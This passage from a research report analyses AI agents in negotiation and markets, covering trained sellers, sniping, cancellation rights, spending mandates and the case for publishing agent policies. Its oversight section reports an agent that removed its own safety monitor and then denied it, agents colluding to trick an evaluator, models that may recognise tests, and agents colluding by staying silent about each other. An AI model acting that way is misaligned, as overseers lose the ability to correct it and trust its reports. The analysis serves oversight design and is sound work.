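In one test, the product had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The trained seller quoted the full list price to all three buyers. Two of them barely raised their bids, but the third raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller made 85% of the profit it would have made at the list price. Before training, the same model had spoken to only one buyer for this product and sold it for $19.00, a profit of 25 cents.

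Quoting a firm, high price tests buyers' budgets. A buyer with little money can't match it, while one with more may raise its offer rather than lose the product. The seller learned this late in training. In the first 12 steps it learned not to sell below cost, and from then until about step 30 it learned to close more deals, though at thin margins. It learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price only after that, and the two skills improved together.

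On products it hadn't seen in training, the trained seller's average reward was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for the best untrained model, GPT-5.1 from 2025 with extended reasoning. The trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the richest buyer, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 contacted more of the buyers, which gave it the chance to find out who could pay, but it tended to settle for a buyer with a mid-range budget.

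Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training for politeness and cooperation makes models concede too quickly. This would also explain why Salesforce's informed sellers gave buyers what they wanted, but neither study tested the explanation directly by comparing versions of a model with and without such training.

However, the main test used the same buyer model that the seller had practised against. Liu and colleagues ran a second test with five buyers drawn from three versions of that model, a wider spread of budgets and no restriction on opening bids. The trained seller's average reward fell to 0.54, while GPT-5.1's rose to 0.40. The trained seller made 71% of its deals with the richest buyer, down from 99.5%.

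The second test was easier in one way, because the richest buyer now made the highest opening bid 64% of the time. It is therefore unclear how much the gap narrowed because the buyers were less familiar and how much because their signals were clearer. The new buyers also came from the same training run as the old one, so they were only somewhat unfamiliar. The trained seller's skill is probably partly general and partly specific to the policy it practised on. An owner who changes an agent's policy from time to time might remove the specific part of a counterparty's advantage.

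Both trained models are small, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and neither study trained a leading model the same way. Stronger models might gain less from the training because they start from a higher level, or more because they learn better strategies. At least for the small models, the experiments conflict because a model that settled too early gained little from information, but learned to hold out when it was rewarded for profit.

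### When talk makes an agent easier to exploit

Language gives a counterparty another way to influence an agent. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, some versions of the fixed program sent messages that reflected its true stance, while others sent uninformative ones. All thirteen models captured less of the surplus when the messages were informative, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, even though the information should have helped them. For four of the thirteen, the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led the models to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them.

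Restricting agents to numbers doesn't protect everyone. In Liang and Xu's experiment, it raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played both sides, but increased the seller's share with Google's middle and top models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that their trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage without messages, so that advantage had depended on what it wrote. The trained seller kept its effect on prices, but in one condition the proportion of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

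The customers who exploited Anthropic's shop agent also needed only words. A firmer rule would have served the shop better than the agent's flexible one, even if every customer had known about the firmer rule. For example, if a separate program had refused any sale below cost, no customer could have talked the agent into giving away a tungsten cube.

An agent may accept a loss even when its instructions forbid it. Liu and colleagues told every seller never to go below its cost, yet one untrained version of Qwen3-30B went below it in 38% of negotiations. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. They conclude that companies using weaker models need an automatic check on the profit from each contract.

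Such a check stops only outright losses. In Liu and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning never sold below cost, but on the sales it made, it earned 18% of the profit available at the list price.

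## What cancellation rights and exposure limits achieve and what they cost

An automatic check can stop an agent from selling below cost only if the agent's cost figure is still right. If the cost has risen and nobody has updated the figure, a losing sale can pass the check. Some remedies give the agent time to correct or withdraw its offer before anyone takes it. Others limit how much the agent can lose when it doesn't do so in time.

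The worked example at the start gives an idea of how quick the agent has to be. There, the agent sells an item worth 100 for 101 and loses 0.45 per arrival, because the value may rise or fall by 20 (with probability 0.1 each) and half of the people who arrive know if it has. Now suppose that the agent catches a share *c* of the changes in time and resets its price to 1 above the new value. Uninformed customers still bring in 1 each on average, because the agent catches rises and falls equally often. Informed buyers profit only from the rises it misses, so it breaks even when

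0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 0.1 × 19 × (1 − *c*),

which gives *c* = 0.47. At a markup of 1, the agent therefore breaks even if it cancels in time after about 47% of price rises. It can lose more than half of the races and still do without the markup of 1.82 that it would otherwise need.

If the agent withdrew its offer after rises but left the price alone after falls, catching 24% of the rises would be enough. Uninformed customers would make up the difference, because they would still pay 101 for an item worth 80 but have fewer chances to buy one worth 120 at that price.

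### Expiry dates and priority for cancellations

An offer with an expiry date lapses without the agent having to notice anything. If shortening the offer's life halves the chances of a rise and a fall to 0.05 each, the loss of 0.45 per arrival becomes a profit of 0.025. But customers who need time to decide then have to hurry or ask for a new quote.

An exchange can also process cancellations before any orders that arrive at nearly the same moment. In the sniping model, the owner of a stale quote would then always withdraw it in time, and the spread would no longer need to cover losses to snipers. However, honest traders would sometimes see an offer vanish just as they accepted it. Priority also doesn't help an owner who hasn't heard the news, and an agent facing a better-informed counterparty usually hasn't.

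### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers have a stronger right, called last look, which lets them refuse a trade after the customer has accepted the quoted price (Global Foreign Exchange Committee, 2017). Before deciding, the dealer checks the customer's credit and whether the price is still current.

*Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (2018) explains why dealers wanted last look. The same dealer often supplies prices to several platforms, and a fast trader can target whichever dealer is last to update its prices. A last-look window of a few milliseconds can neutralise that advantage.

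The right to reject a trade after the customer accepts also gives the dealer a free option in place of the customer's. In the standing-offer example, suppose an uninformed customer accepts at 101 and the agent then waits to see whether the value changes. If it rejects the trade after any change, the customers whose trades go through overpay by 1, as they expected. If it rejects only after rises, the quoted price is still 101, but these customers overpay by 1 in eight trades out of nine and by 21 in the other, an average of 3.22.

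In 2015, Barclays agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $150 million over its use of last look. According to Steptoe's *NYDFS Cracks Down on Last Look*, the bank's system held each order for a set time and rejected it if the market moved too far. Barclays had designed it to protect against traders with faster systems, according to Shearman & Sterling's *US New York State Department of Financial Services Enforcement Order against Barclays* (2015). But it sometimes rejected clients' orders because price changes during the hold had made them unprofitable for the bank. When clients asked about the rejected trades, Barclays did not tell them the reason, according to Private Banker International's *Barclays to pay additional $150m penalty to New York regulator* (2015).

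The industry has since narrowed the right. The committee's code bars dealers from using a customer's request to trade for themselves during the window. *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look* reports that the committee also ruled out any extra hold time, which some dealers had used to watch what happened after a request. FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices* reports that Britain's regulator takes the same view of deliberate delays. *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (2026) says that institutional dealers now decide as soon as a request arrives, and suggests calling this "price validation" instead of last look. The dealer can still refuse if its price went out of date while the request was in transit, but it can no longer wait to see whether the trade turns out well.

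### Delays on incoming orders

The American stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). A delay that applies equally to orders and cancellations doesn't change who wins a race between them. But it helps offers that the exchange reprices itself, such as those pegged to the midpoint of prices elsewhere, because the exchange can update them while the sniper's order is still waiting. The drawback is that traders in a hurry have to wait slightly longer.

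An AI shop could do much the same by having its software check the gold price between a customer's acceptance and the sale. The Anthropic staff who tried to buy gold bars below their market value would then have gained nothing, and customers would wait about a second longer.

Traders also look for ways around timing rules. *Libra* (Mavroudis, 2019) describes how traders on an American futures exchange held a place in the queue without committing to the trade. Just before an economic announcement, they sent an order in several network fragments but held back the last one. If the news was good for them, they sent the missing fragment. If not, they sent a corrupted one so that the exchange discarded the order.

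Libra, a rule for the sequence in which an exchange handles competing orders, is designed to resist such tricks. Its designers tested it on a live currency exchange with more than 5,000 users at 900 firms, and report that it reduced sniping and had little effect on existing trading strategies. One of the designers worked for Refinitiv, a financial data company that runs currency-trading platforms, so the test was not disinterested.

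### Batch auctions and the best interval

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then fills them all at a single price. The owner of a stale quote can cancel it any time before the auction. If the owner doesn't cancel, the snipers have to outbid one another. Suppose a fund is worth 110 pence and the stale quote offers it at 102. Two snipers who know this will each bid almost 110, so the owner of the quote gets most of the 8 pence difference. But a sniper with no rivals can still buy at 102.

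According to Aldridge, the cost of a batch auction falls and then rises as the interval between auctions gets longer. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Sniping costs 8 pence a minute under continuous trading. Auctions prevent it unless the news arrives in the last tenth of a second of the interval, when the owner has no time to cancel. Waiting costs traders 0.2 pence a minute for each second of the interval.

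| Interval | Cost of sniping | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| 2 seconds | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 seconds | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

Estimates of the best interval between auctions depend on the asset. Fricke and Gerig calculate that it is a few seconds for a typical large American stock, as cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026). Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu in which the best interval depends on how news arrives. Auctions should follow the timing of scheduled news, but they should be much more frequent than the news if it comes at random.

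The best evidence from practice comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which shortened the interval between its batch auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. This improved overall market quality, although measures of how well prices reflected information gave mixed results. In 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. According to the research Aldridge reviews, shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and more efficiently priced, while large companies' prices improved only slightly. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Batching had therefore protected these individuals from faster traders but made the market less liquid.

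In Europe, periodic auctions run alongside continuous markets and mostly take their prices from them. The European securities regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were pegged to prices set elsewhere. The auctions can't replace continuous markets if they depend on those markets for prices.

In Aldridge's simulation, batch auctions produce the least total benefit for traders. Continuous public exchanges produce 52% more, and dark pools (venues that hide orders until after the trade) do better still. Batch auctions do worse mainly because they make even the most urgent traders wait, and because rationing orders within a batch drives some traders away. Aldridge is affiliated with a company that is developing a dark pool.

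### What one second is worth

A dealer who can't update quickly might instead turn away customers who look informed. Adadurov and colleagues worked out how much of this screening makes up for a given delay.

In the standing-offer example, suppose a slow seller leaves its price unattended for twice as long as a fast one, so that the chance of a rise is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The fast seller breaks even at a markup of 1.82. At that markup, the slow seller loses twice as much to informed buyers, so it has to turn away half of them to match the fast seller's price. In general, the share it has to turn away is

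1 − (fast seller's loss to informed buyers) / (slow seller's loss to informed buyers),

with both losses measured at the fast seller's break-even markup.

Adadurov and colleagues applied this to four Uniswap pools that traded ether against a digital dollar between June and August 2026. Using prices from the exchange Binance, they compared a twelve-second delay, the time between blocks on the pools' blockchain, with a one-second delay. The average price change was 1.880 basis points over twelve seconds and 0.292 over one second, which is 84.5% less. If informed orders are rare, a dealer exposed for twelve seconds would have to reject 84.5% of them to match a dealer exposed for one second.

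The usual model, in which prices move continuously and at random, gives a lower figure of 1 − 1/√12, or 71.1%, because the average price change grows with the square root of time. But the Binance price didn't change in 73% of seconds, and it tended to jump when it did change. If jumps were so rare that twelve seconds never contained more than one, waiting twelve times as long would make a loss twelve times as likely, and the figure would be 1 − 1/12, or 91.7%. The measured figure lies between the two.

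The blockchain occasionally skips a block for reasons unrelated to the market, which leaves the pools exposed for 24 or 36 seconds. Adadurov and colleagues used these gaps as a natural experiment to estimate that doubling the exposure time makes the price change since a pool's last update about 36% larger.

The screening figure probably overstates how well slow dealers can do. It was calculated as if screening were free and never rejected an ordinary customer, but any real filter turns away some ordinary customers and lets some better-informed traders through. An open pool can't screen at all. Speed also has a drawback. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, one-second intervals raised the number of arbitrages between pools and ordinary exchanges by 535%.

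### Caps on quantity and total loss

An agent that can't be quick or selective can still limit how much it sells at one price. Suppose that in the standing-offer example, 100 people arrive before the agent reviews its price of 101. If the value hasn't risen, only the 50 uninformed people buy. If it has risen, all 100 want to buy, and the agent loses 19 on each sale.

| Most the agent will sell before a review | Loss after a rise | Average result over all cases |
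|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,900 | −45 |
| 75 | 1,425 | +2.50 |
| 50 | 950 | +50 |
| 10 | 190 | +10 |

A cap of 10 limits the loss from a single rise to 10 × 19 = 190, however many informed buyers turn up. With a cap of 50, the agent sells 50 items whether the value has risen, fallen or stayed the same, so informed buyers can no longer make it sell more when selling is a mistake. This eliminates adverse selection, and the agent earns its markup of 1 per item on average. A tighter cap reduces the worst loss further but turns away ordinary customers every time.

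The ideal cap equals ordinary demand, which a real seller knows only roughly. The cap also has to cover the whole offer, because people can get around a per-customer limit by opening more accounts. If the agent reopens at 101 without checking the value, the cap only postpones the loss.

A seller can also treat a run of sales as a warning. In the example, half of the arrivals buy in normal times and all buy after the value rises. If the agent can see who leaves without buying, it can withdraw the offer after ten sales in a row. This again limits the loss to 190 if the rise comes before the first sale. When the value hasn't risen, there is only about a 4% chance of ten sales in a row over 100 arrivals, so the agent keeps most of its ordinary business and averages a profit of about 120. Stopping after five in a row would halve the worst loss but cause a false alarm 81% of the time.

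Part of that profit comes from uninformed customers, who still overpay after a fall but have fewer chances of a bargain after a rise. A buyer who knows the rule can also defeat it by having someone ask for a quote after every ninth sale and turn it down. A cap on the total is cruder but harder to evade.

Some market makers use pricing rules that limit their total loss. Aldridge describes one that the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. The price of a contract rises with each purchase according to a public formula, and a parameter *b* sets how slowly. Suppose *b* is 100 and the market starts at even odds. Someone who knows that the event will happen can buy 100 contracts for $62, which pushes the price from 50 cents to 73 cents. The market maker will lose $38 on them. However many more contracts people buy, its total loss can't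 exceed *b* × ln 2, or $69. A larger *b* makes each trade move the price less, but raises the maximum loss in proportion.

The market's operator pays this as a subsidy, which is worthwhile mainly when there are few other traders. Polymarket, now one of the largest prediction markets, began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, where traders set their own prices.

### Fees that rise with volatility

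A fee protects a pool because arbitrageurs trade only when the gap between the pool's price and the market price exceeds it. Ghasemlu (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers*, uses a formula from Milionis and colleagues for the share of loss-versus-rebalancing that remains after a fee *f*:

1 / (1 + *f* × √(2*B*) / σ),

where *B* is the number of blocks a day and σ is the daily volatility. With 7,200 blocks a day, a volatility of 5% and a fee of 0.3%, about 12% of the loss remains, so it falls from 3.1 basis points a day to 0.38. If volatility doubles, the loss before fees is four times as large and 22% of it gets through. The pool then loses 2.7 basis points a day, about seven times as much as before.

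Ghasemlu proves that the best fee rises with volatility, and that a fixed fee is best when volatility is constant. In simulations, a fee that followed volatility always did better than the best fixed fee, but only modestly. Ordinary traders pay for the protection, and if the fee is too high, they leave and the pool loses the income meant to cover its losses.

### Pools that expose part of their funds

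*Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (Ko and Jeong, 2026) proposes a pool that makes only part of its money available in each block. If the price of ether rises by 5% and stays there, the earlier example of an ordinary pool with 100 ether and $200,000 loses $122 to arbitrageurs straight away. If only half of the money is available in each block, they take $61 in the first block. The pool then combines the half that has moved to the new price with the half that hasn't, so its price in the next block is only about half as far behind. Arbitrageurs take about $15 in that block, then $4, then $1, bringing the total to $81.

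The pool loses a third less than an ordinary pool, and making a smaller share available doesn't save much more. If the active share is *a* and price changes are small, the loss is about 1/(2 − *a*) of an ordinary pool's. Even a tiny active share therefore saves no more than half, because the pool catches up slowly and old price gaps build up.

In return, large customers get worse prices from the half-active pool. Ignoring fees, someone who spends $20,000 gets 8.33 ether from it, compared with 9.09 from the ordinary pool. The pool's holdings also drift from the intended balance between the two assets. The pool must not divide its money more than once per block, because otherwise a trader could split an order into many small ones and get the ordinary pool's terms.

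### Selling the right to arbitrage

A pool can charge for arbitrage instead of preventing it. *An Automated Market Maker Minimizing Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (McMenamin, Daza and Mazorra, 2022) describes a pool called Diamond, where whoever corrects the pool's price must give it a fixed share of the gain. If that share is 90%, the 5% rise costs the pool about $12 on average instead of $122. Arbitrageurs compete for the remaining 10% by bidding for the right to trade first in the block.

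If Diamond leaves too small a share for whoever corrects the price, nobody may bother to correct it, and ordinary customers have to wait until someone does. Diamond therefore lowers its own share when activity stops, to zero if necessary. Its users can still lose money to someone who trades just ahead of them.

A rival design auctions the right to make the first trade before anyone knows how far the price will move. McMenamin and colleagues object that a bidder who privately knows about large upcoming orders can take more from the pool than it pays, which would give the auction its own adverse selection problem.

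Pools could also correct one another's prices. *Defensive Rebalancing in Networks of Automated Market Makers* (Devorsetz and Herlihy, 2026) gives an example with three pools that trade dollars for euros, euros for pounds and pounds for dollars. Each holds one unit of one currency and three of the other. An arbitrageur who trades $1 around the circle ends up with $1.93. If each pool first passes one unit of its larger holding to the next pool, all three hold two units of each currency and the arbitrageur can't gain anything. This works only if the pools act before the arbitrageur does, which the analysis assumes.

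### Spending mandates for AI agents

A spending mandate authorises an agent to spend up to a set amount, with a specified merchant, until a set time. Payment software can refuse any payment outside these terms, so a seller who talks the agent into a bad deal still can't collect more than the mandate allows. The amount has to cap total spending, since a limit of $20 per purchase doesn't stop a thousand purchases.

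The expiry date guards against outdated instructions. The procurement agent in Reid and colleagues' example overspent because it missed a correction to its spending limit. If its mandate had lapsed every evening, or the payment software had checked the current limit before paying, the correction would have taken effect. In exchange, the company would have had to renew the mandate daily or risk a good deal falling through overnight.

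A mandate can also reveal the agent's reservation price. A seller who sees a $20,000 spending limit knows the most the agent will pay, just as the block producer in the earlier example knew the least ether a user would accept. The agent should therefore prove that a payment is authorised without showing the limit. The x402 payment standard, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, suits this approach because the seller doesn't need to know the limit. As Aldridge describes it, a server states its price, the agent signs a payment, and an intermediary verifies and settles it before the server delivers.

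Within the limit, a mandate does nothing about price. An agent authorised to spend $500 can still pay $500 for something worth $300.

### Why a promise that can be withdrawn is worth less

The main objection to cancellation rights is that customers value an offer partly because they can rely on it. Mather (2000) points out in *Firm Offers Under the UCC and the CISG* that a buyer who must spend time and money investigating a deal is unlikely to do so if the seller can withdraw at any moment.

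Suppose a buyer would have to pay an engineer $2,000 to find out whether a machine fits its factory. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case the buyer would gain $10,000 by accepting the offer. If the offer is certain to stay open, the investigation is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 2,000 = $3,000.

If the buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the seller will withdraw first, it is worth

0.5 × 0.3 × 10,000 − 2,000 = −$500.

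The buyer then doesn't investigate, and the seller loses a possible sale.

The best reply is that the seller can say in advance when it will withdraw. Suppose it promises to keep the offer open unless a published steel price rises by more than 10%, and the chance of such a rise is 15%. The investigation is then worth 0.5 × 0.85 × 10,000 − 2,000 = $2,250, three quarters of its value under an unconditional promise. The seller is protected against the change it fears most, and the buyer can check the steel price to see whether the seller has kept its promise.

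Barclays' clients knew that the bank might reject a trade, but not why it had done so, so they could not check its decisions. If a dealer publishes the price change at which it rejects trades, applies that threshold in both directions and adds no delay, its customers can compare its rejections with market records. Ordinary software can enforce a public cap or trigger for an AI agent.

A trigger works only for events that somebody anticipated and that both sides can observe, so it doesn't protect the seller against a buyer with private information. Other people can also set it off deliberately. If an agent withdraws after ten sales in a row, a competitor can stop it from selling for the day by buying ten items. This costs the competitor a total of 10 in markup if it can resell the items for 100 each.

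### The law of firm offers

American commercial law contains a compromise of this kind. Mather explains that someone who made an offer could traditionally revoke it at any time before acceptance, even after promising not to, unless the other side had paid for the promise. Buyers and sellers of goods rarely arranged such a payment.

Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most states have adopted, changed this for merchants. If a merchant offers to buy or sell goods in a signed document and promises there to keep the offer open, the merchant can't revoke it during the stated time, or for a reasonable time if none is stated. The promise binds the merchant for no more than three months in either case.

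According to the official comment printed with the D.C. Code, a free promise for longer than three months binds the merchant only for the first three, though the merchant can then renew it. If the other side pays for the promise, it can last as long as they both like. Requiring payment for a longer promise fits the economics, since the promise is an option, and an option is worth more the longer it lasts.

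The comment also allows an offer to be firm until a stated event that will happen within the three months. For example, a merchant could promise to hold a price until the next official crop report and avoid being bound by the old price once the report is out.

Mather argues that "this offer will expire on June 1" normally sets only a last date for acceptance, so the seller can still withdraw in May. An offer that "will be held open until June 1" probably binds the seller until then. An AI agent that writes its own offers could easily substitute the second phrase for the first and grant an option that its principal never intended.

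To prevent a merchant from promising by mistake to keep an offer open, the section also requires the merchant to sign that clause separately if it appears on a form the other side supplied. A company could apply a similar rule to an AI agent that fills in other firms' forms by requiring a person to approve any such clause.

Some states have updated the section for electronic business. New York replaced "signed writing" with "signed record" on 3 June 2026, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205* shows, and the D.C. Code now uses the same words. The section limits only how long a merchant is bound, so a merchant who also wants to limit the quantity has to say so in the offer.

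## Whether overseers can see a policy that counterparties cannot

An AI agent's overseers (the company that runs it, the developer that trained it, and regulators) want to know what it will do so that they can catch mistakes. Its counterparties want the same information to get better terms, and they can read whatever a company publishes for overseers. Similarly, a court can enforce a merchant's firm offer because it is in writing, and the buyer reads the same document as the judge.

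### What publication lets outsiders check

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the new version's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

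OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written about an earlier version of the Spec, explains that a public target helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended or a bug. Anthropic gives nearly the same reason for publishing its constitution. For example, Constantin notes that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new oversight section in the Spec released a week later, under which a model should support correction and shutdown and make its actions easy to follow. Anyone who reads that section can see that an agent that removes its own monitor is malfunctioning.

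But outsiders know about that agent only because OpenAI told them. They can't tell from a published standard whether a model meets it, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Some of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible, and Anthropic reports known departures from its constitution in the documents that accompany new models.

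Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution contains every policy that the company's models follow. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and doesn't include every internal policy distinction in it. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity, and has some specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully cover.

### What a counterparty can learn from the same documents

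A default is what a model does when nobody has told it otherwise. If a purchasing agent's instructions are carelessly written, a seller can therefore look up how the agent will probably fill the gaps.

A seller could also use the constitution's distinction between principals and other people in the conversation. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions, but also to the interests of others, including the seller. The seller can infer that giving Claude orders is pointless, but that describing how a low price would hurt the seller's staff might work. OpenAI's value of "care" similarly covers the circumstances of everyone a model's actions affect. It is uncertain whether such appeals would succeed, though persuasive messages did worsen the models' results in the bargaining tests by Zhang and colleagues.

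An agent that never lies can still reveal information by declining to answer. Suppose a seller knows that an agent follows this policy and asks whether the agent could pay more than $400. If the agent says no when its limit is $400 or less and declines when its limit is higher, the seller can infer from a refusal that the agent could pay more. To protect its limit, the agent has to decline every question of this kind, even when a truthful answer would help it.

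*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses when to give a model firm rules and when to rely on its judgment. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but they can produce bad results in situations their writers didn't foresee. The document generally favors judgment, except where errors would be severe, judgment may be unreliable, or the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation.

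Bargaining over price often fits that last case. A counterparty can plan around a published rule but can't argue with it. From a published list of considerations, the counterparty can learn which arguments to try. Anthropic's shop agent was using its judgment when customers talked it into discounts.

### Principles and operating limits

A company can publish an agent's principles without publishing what the agent will pay. In the split-the-difference game described earlier, a seller lost nothing by revealing its bargaining formula but lost $5 by revealing its reservation price. A company can publish the rule "this agent never spends more than its owner authorised" and keep the amount secret.

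The way companies set up AI agents already allows overseers to see a policy that counterparties cannot. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. A $500 spending limit comes from a developer or a user, so OpenAI doesn't need to know it or publish it.

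System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation, are a harder case. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that Anthropic shares its system prompts while other AI labs keep theirs private. It quotes an instruction to avoid bullet points if the user asks, which no seller could exploit. But a retailer might put its lowest acceptable price in a system prompt, and would have to move that price elsewhere before publishing the rest.

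### Programs that know only part of each other

In the earlier account of program equilibrium, programs such as DupocBot read each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues extend this to partial transparency, where a program receives only a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. Real agents are often in this position. They may be able to question another agent without seeing its code, or may know only which company made it.

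The model works as follows.

1. Each player submits a program.
2. A fixed rule, which a designer can choose, turns each program into a belief and passes it to the other side. If the rule always sends the same belief, the programs learn nothing. If it names the opponent with certainty, they are fully transparent.
3. Each program goes through the list it has received and adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which it would cooperate.
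4. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution level, and otherwise defects.

Suppose DupocBot receives a belief that its opponent has a 50% chance of being another DupocBot, a 30% chance of being CooperateBot and a 20% chance of being DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 80%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9. If it cooperates and the opponent is DefectBot, DefectBot exploits it, so DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation doesn't hold under partial transparency.

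Duclaux and colleagues also prove that partial information is useless if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. The opponent can respond only to what it sees, so a player who secretly switches to defecting gets the same response as before and gains from the switch. The only stable outcomes without randomisation are therefore those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

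A published behaviour document has this weakness, because its text stays the same whatever the model does. Testing a model helps only if the model can't tell a test from a real deal, as with the simulations described earlier. The October Spec addresses this with a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz points out that the rule ought to cover all effects, not only side effects. The rule is also hard to check by testing, since a model that breaks it may recognise tests.

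### When transparency helps agents collude

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how cooperation changes as programs learn more about each other. They reused the eight programs from their earlier simulations and set each payoff to one less than the corresponding dollar amount in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's belief removes, and raised it from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. The beliefs reflected how similarly programs behaved in one version and how similar their code was in the other.

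With behaviour-based beliefs and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. If all eight programs are equally likely at first and uncertainty is measured in bits, 48% transparency still leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

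Less cautious programs needed less information to cooperate fully. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation began at 14% transparency with behaviour-based beliefs and 7% with code-based ones. At a level of 1, full cooperation required complete transparency. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling.

These sharp thresholds depend partly on the unsettled question about proof length. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the opposite answer and still found full cooperation at high transparency, but it no longer began at a single point.

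Most of this report treats cooperation as the good outcome, but Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a danger, because some methods of overseeing AI rely on agents to criticise or report each other. Suppose two agents check each other's purchases for the same company, and each has noticed the other overspending. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each would gain by reporting the other, but both do better when both keep quiet than when both report. In that case, they cooperate by keeping quiet, which is collusion against the company.

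In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This shows that agents can collude to their own detriment, but it doesn't show that transparency caused the collusion.

The experiment gives overseers a reason to distinguish what they can see of the agents from what the agents can see of each other. A company can read both of its purchasing agents' records without letting either agent read the other's. Deciding what agents can see of each other is harder when they belong to different companies, because information that lets a buyer's agent and a seller's agent trust each other could also help two sellers' agents keep prices high. The experiment used eight hand-picked programs, so it can't show how much today's language models need to know about each other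 before they collude.

### Confidential audit

An auditor can read the whole policy in private and publish only a verdict. Counterparties then learn whether the agent follows its public rules without learning its limits.

Everyone has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is harder if the company pays the auditor. The company also has to trust the auditor to keep the policy secret. An auditor who knows that an agent will pay $500 for something it usually buys for $400 could sell that knowledge to a supplier for up to $100 per purchase.

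The company might also show the auditor one policy and run another. To prevent this, the auditor can publish a hash of the approved version, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. However, if the file contained only a spending limit, a supplier could hash every amount from $1 to $100,000 and see which one matched, so the company has to add a long random string to the file first. Someone still has to check that the agent in use matches the published hash.

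An auditor can't tell from a fingerprint how a language model will behave, so the auditor also has to test the model or examine its past deals. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its deals, a random sample of 100 deals has a 37% chance of containing no violations, and a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

### Proving that a hidden limit meets a public rule

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in an auditor. Suppose a bank has authorised an agent to spend up to $500. The agent wants to prove to a seller that it can pay $320 without revealing its limit.

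1. The bank picks a long random string and hashes it 500 times in a row, once for each dollar. It signs the final result for the seller to see and gives the original string to the agent.
2. The agent hashes the string 180 times and sends the result to the seller.
3. The seller hashes this another 320 times. Since 180 + 320 = 500, the seller ends up with the result that the bank signed.

An agent with a limit of $300 couldn't prove that its limit is at least $320, because it would have to run the hash function backwards for 20 steps. The value an agent sends as proof looks equally random whether its limit is $320 or $5,000, so the seller learns only that the limit is at least $320.

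Zero-knowledge proofs, a more general method, can show that a hidden policy meets a more complicated rule, such as charging every customer by the same formula. They are easiest to use for short, exact rules. A proof about a large language model's decision would have to cover billions of calculations, and would show only that the model had produced the decision, not that the decision was sensible.

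The seller has to trust the hash function, the software and the bank that signed the limit, while the agent's owner has to trust that the rule is right and that its inputs are true and up to date.

Proofs can also leak information. If the agent will prove on request whether it can pay any given amount, a seller can halve the remaining range with each question and find a limit anywhere between $1 and $1,000 in ten questions. The agent should offer a proof only for a price that both sides have already agreed on.

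### Hardware that lets an agent inspect and forget

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can look at something and then verifiably forget it. It starts from a paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once the buyer has inspected it, they already have it. If the buyer could prove that they had forgotten whatever they decided not to buy, the seller could safely show them the information before being paid.
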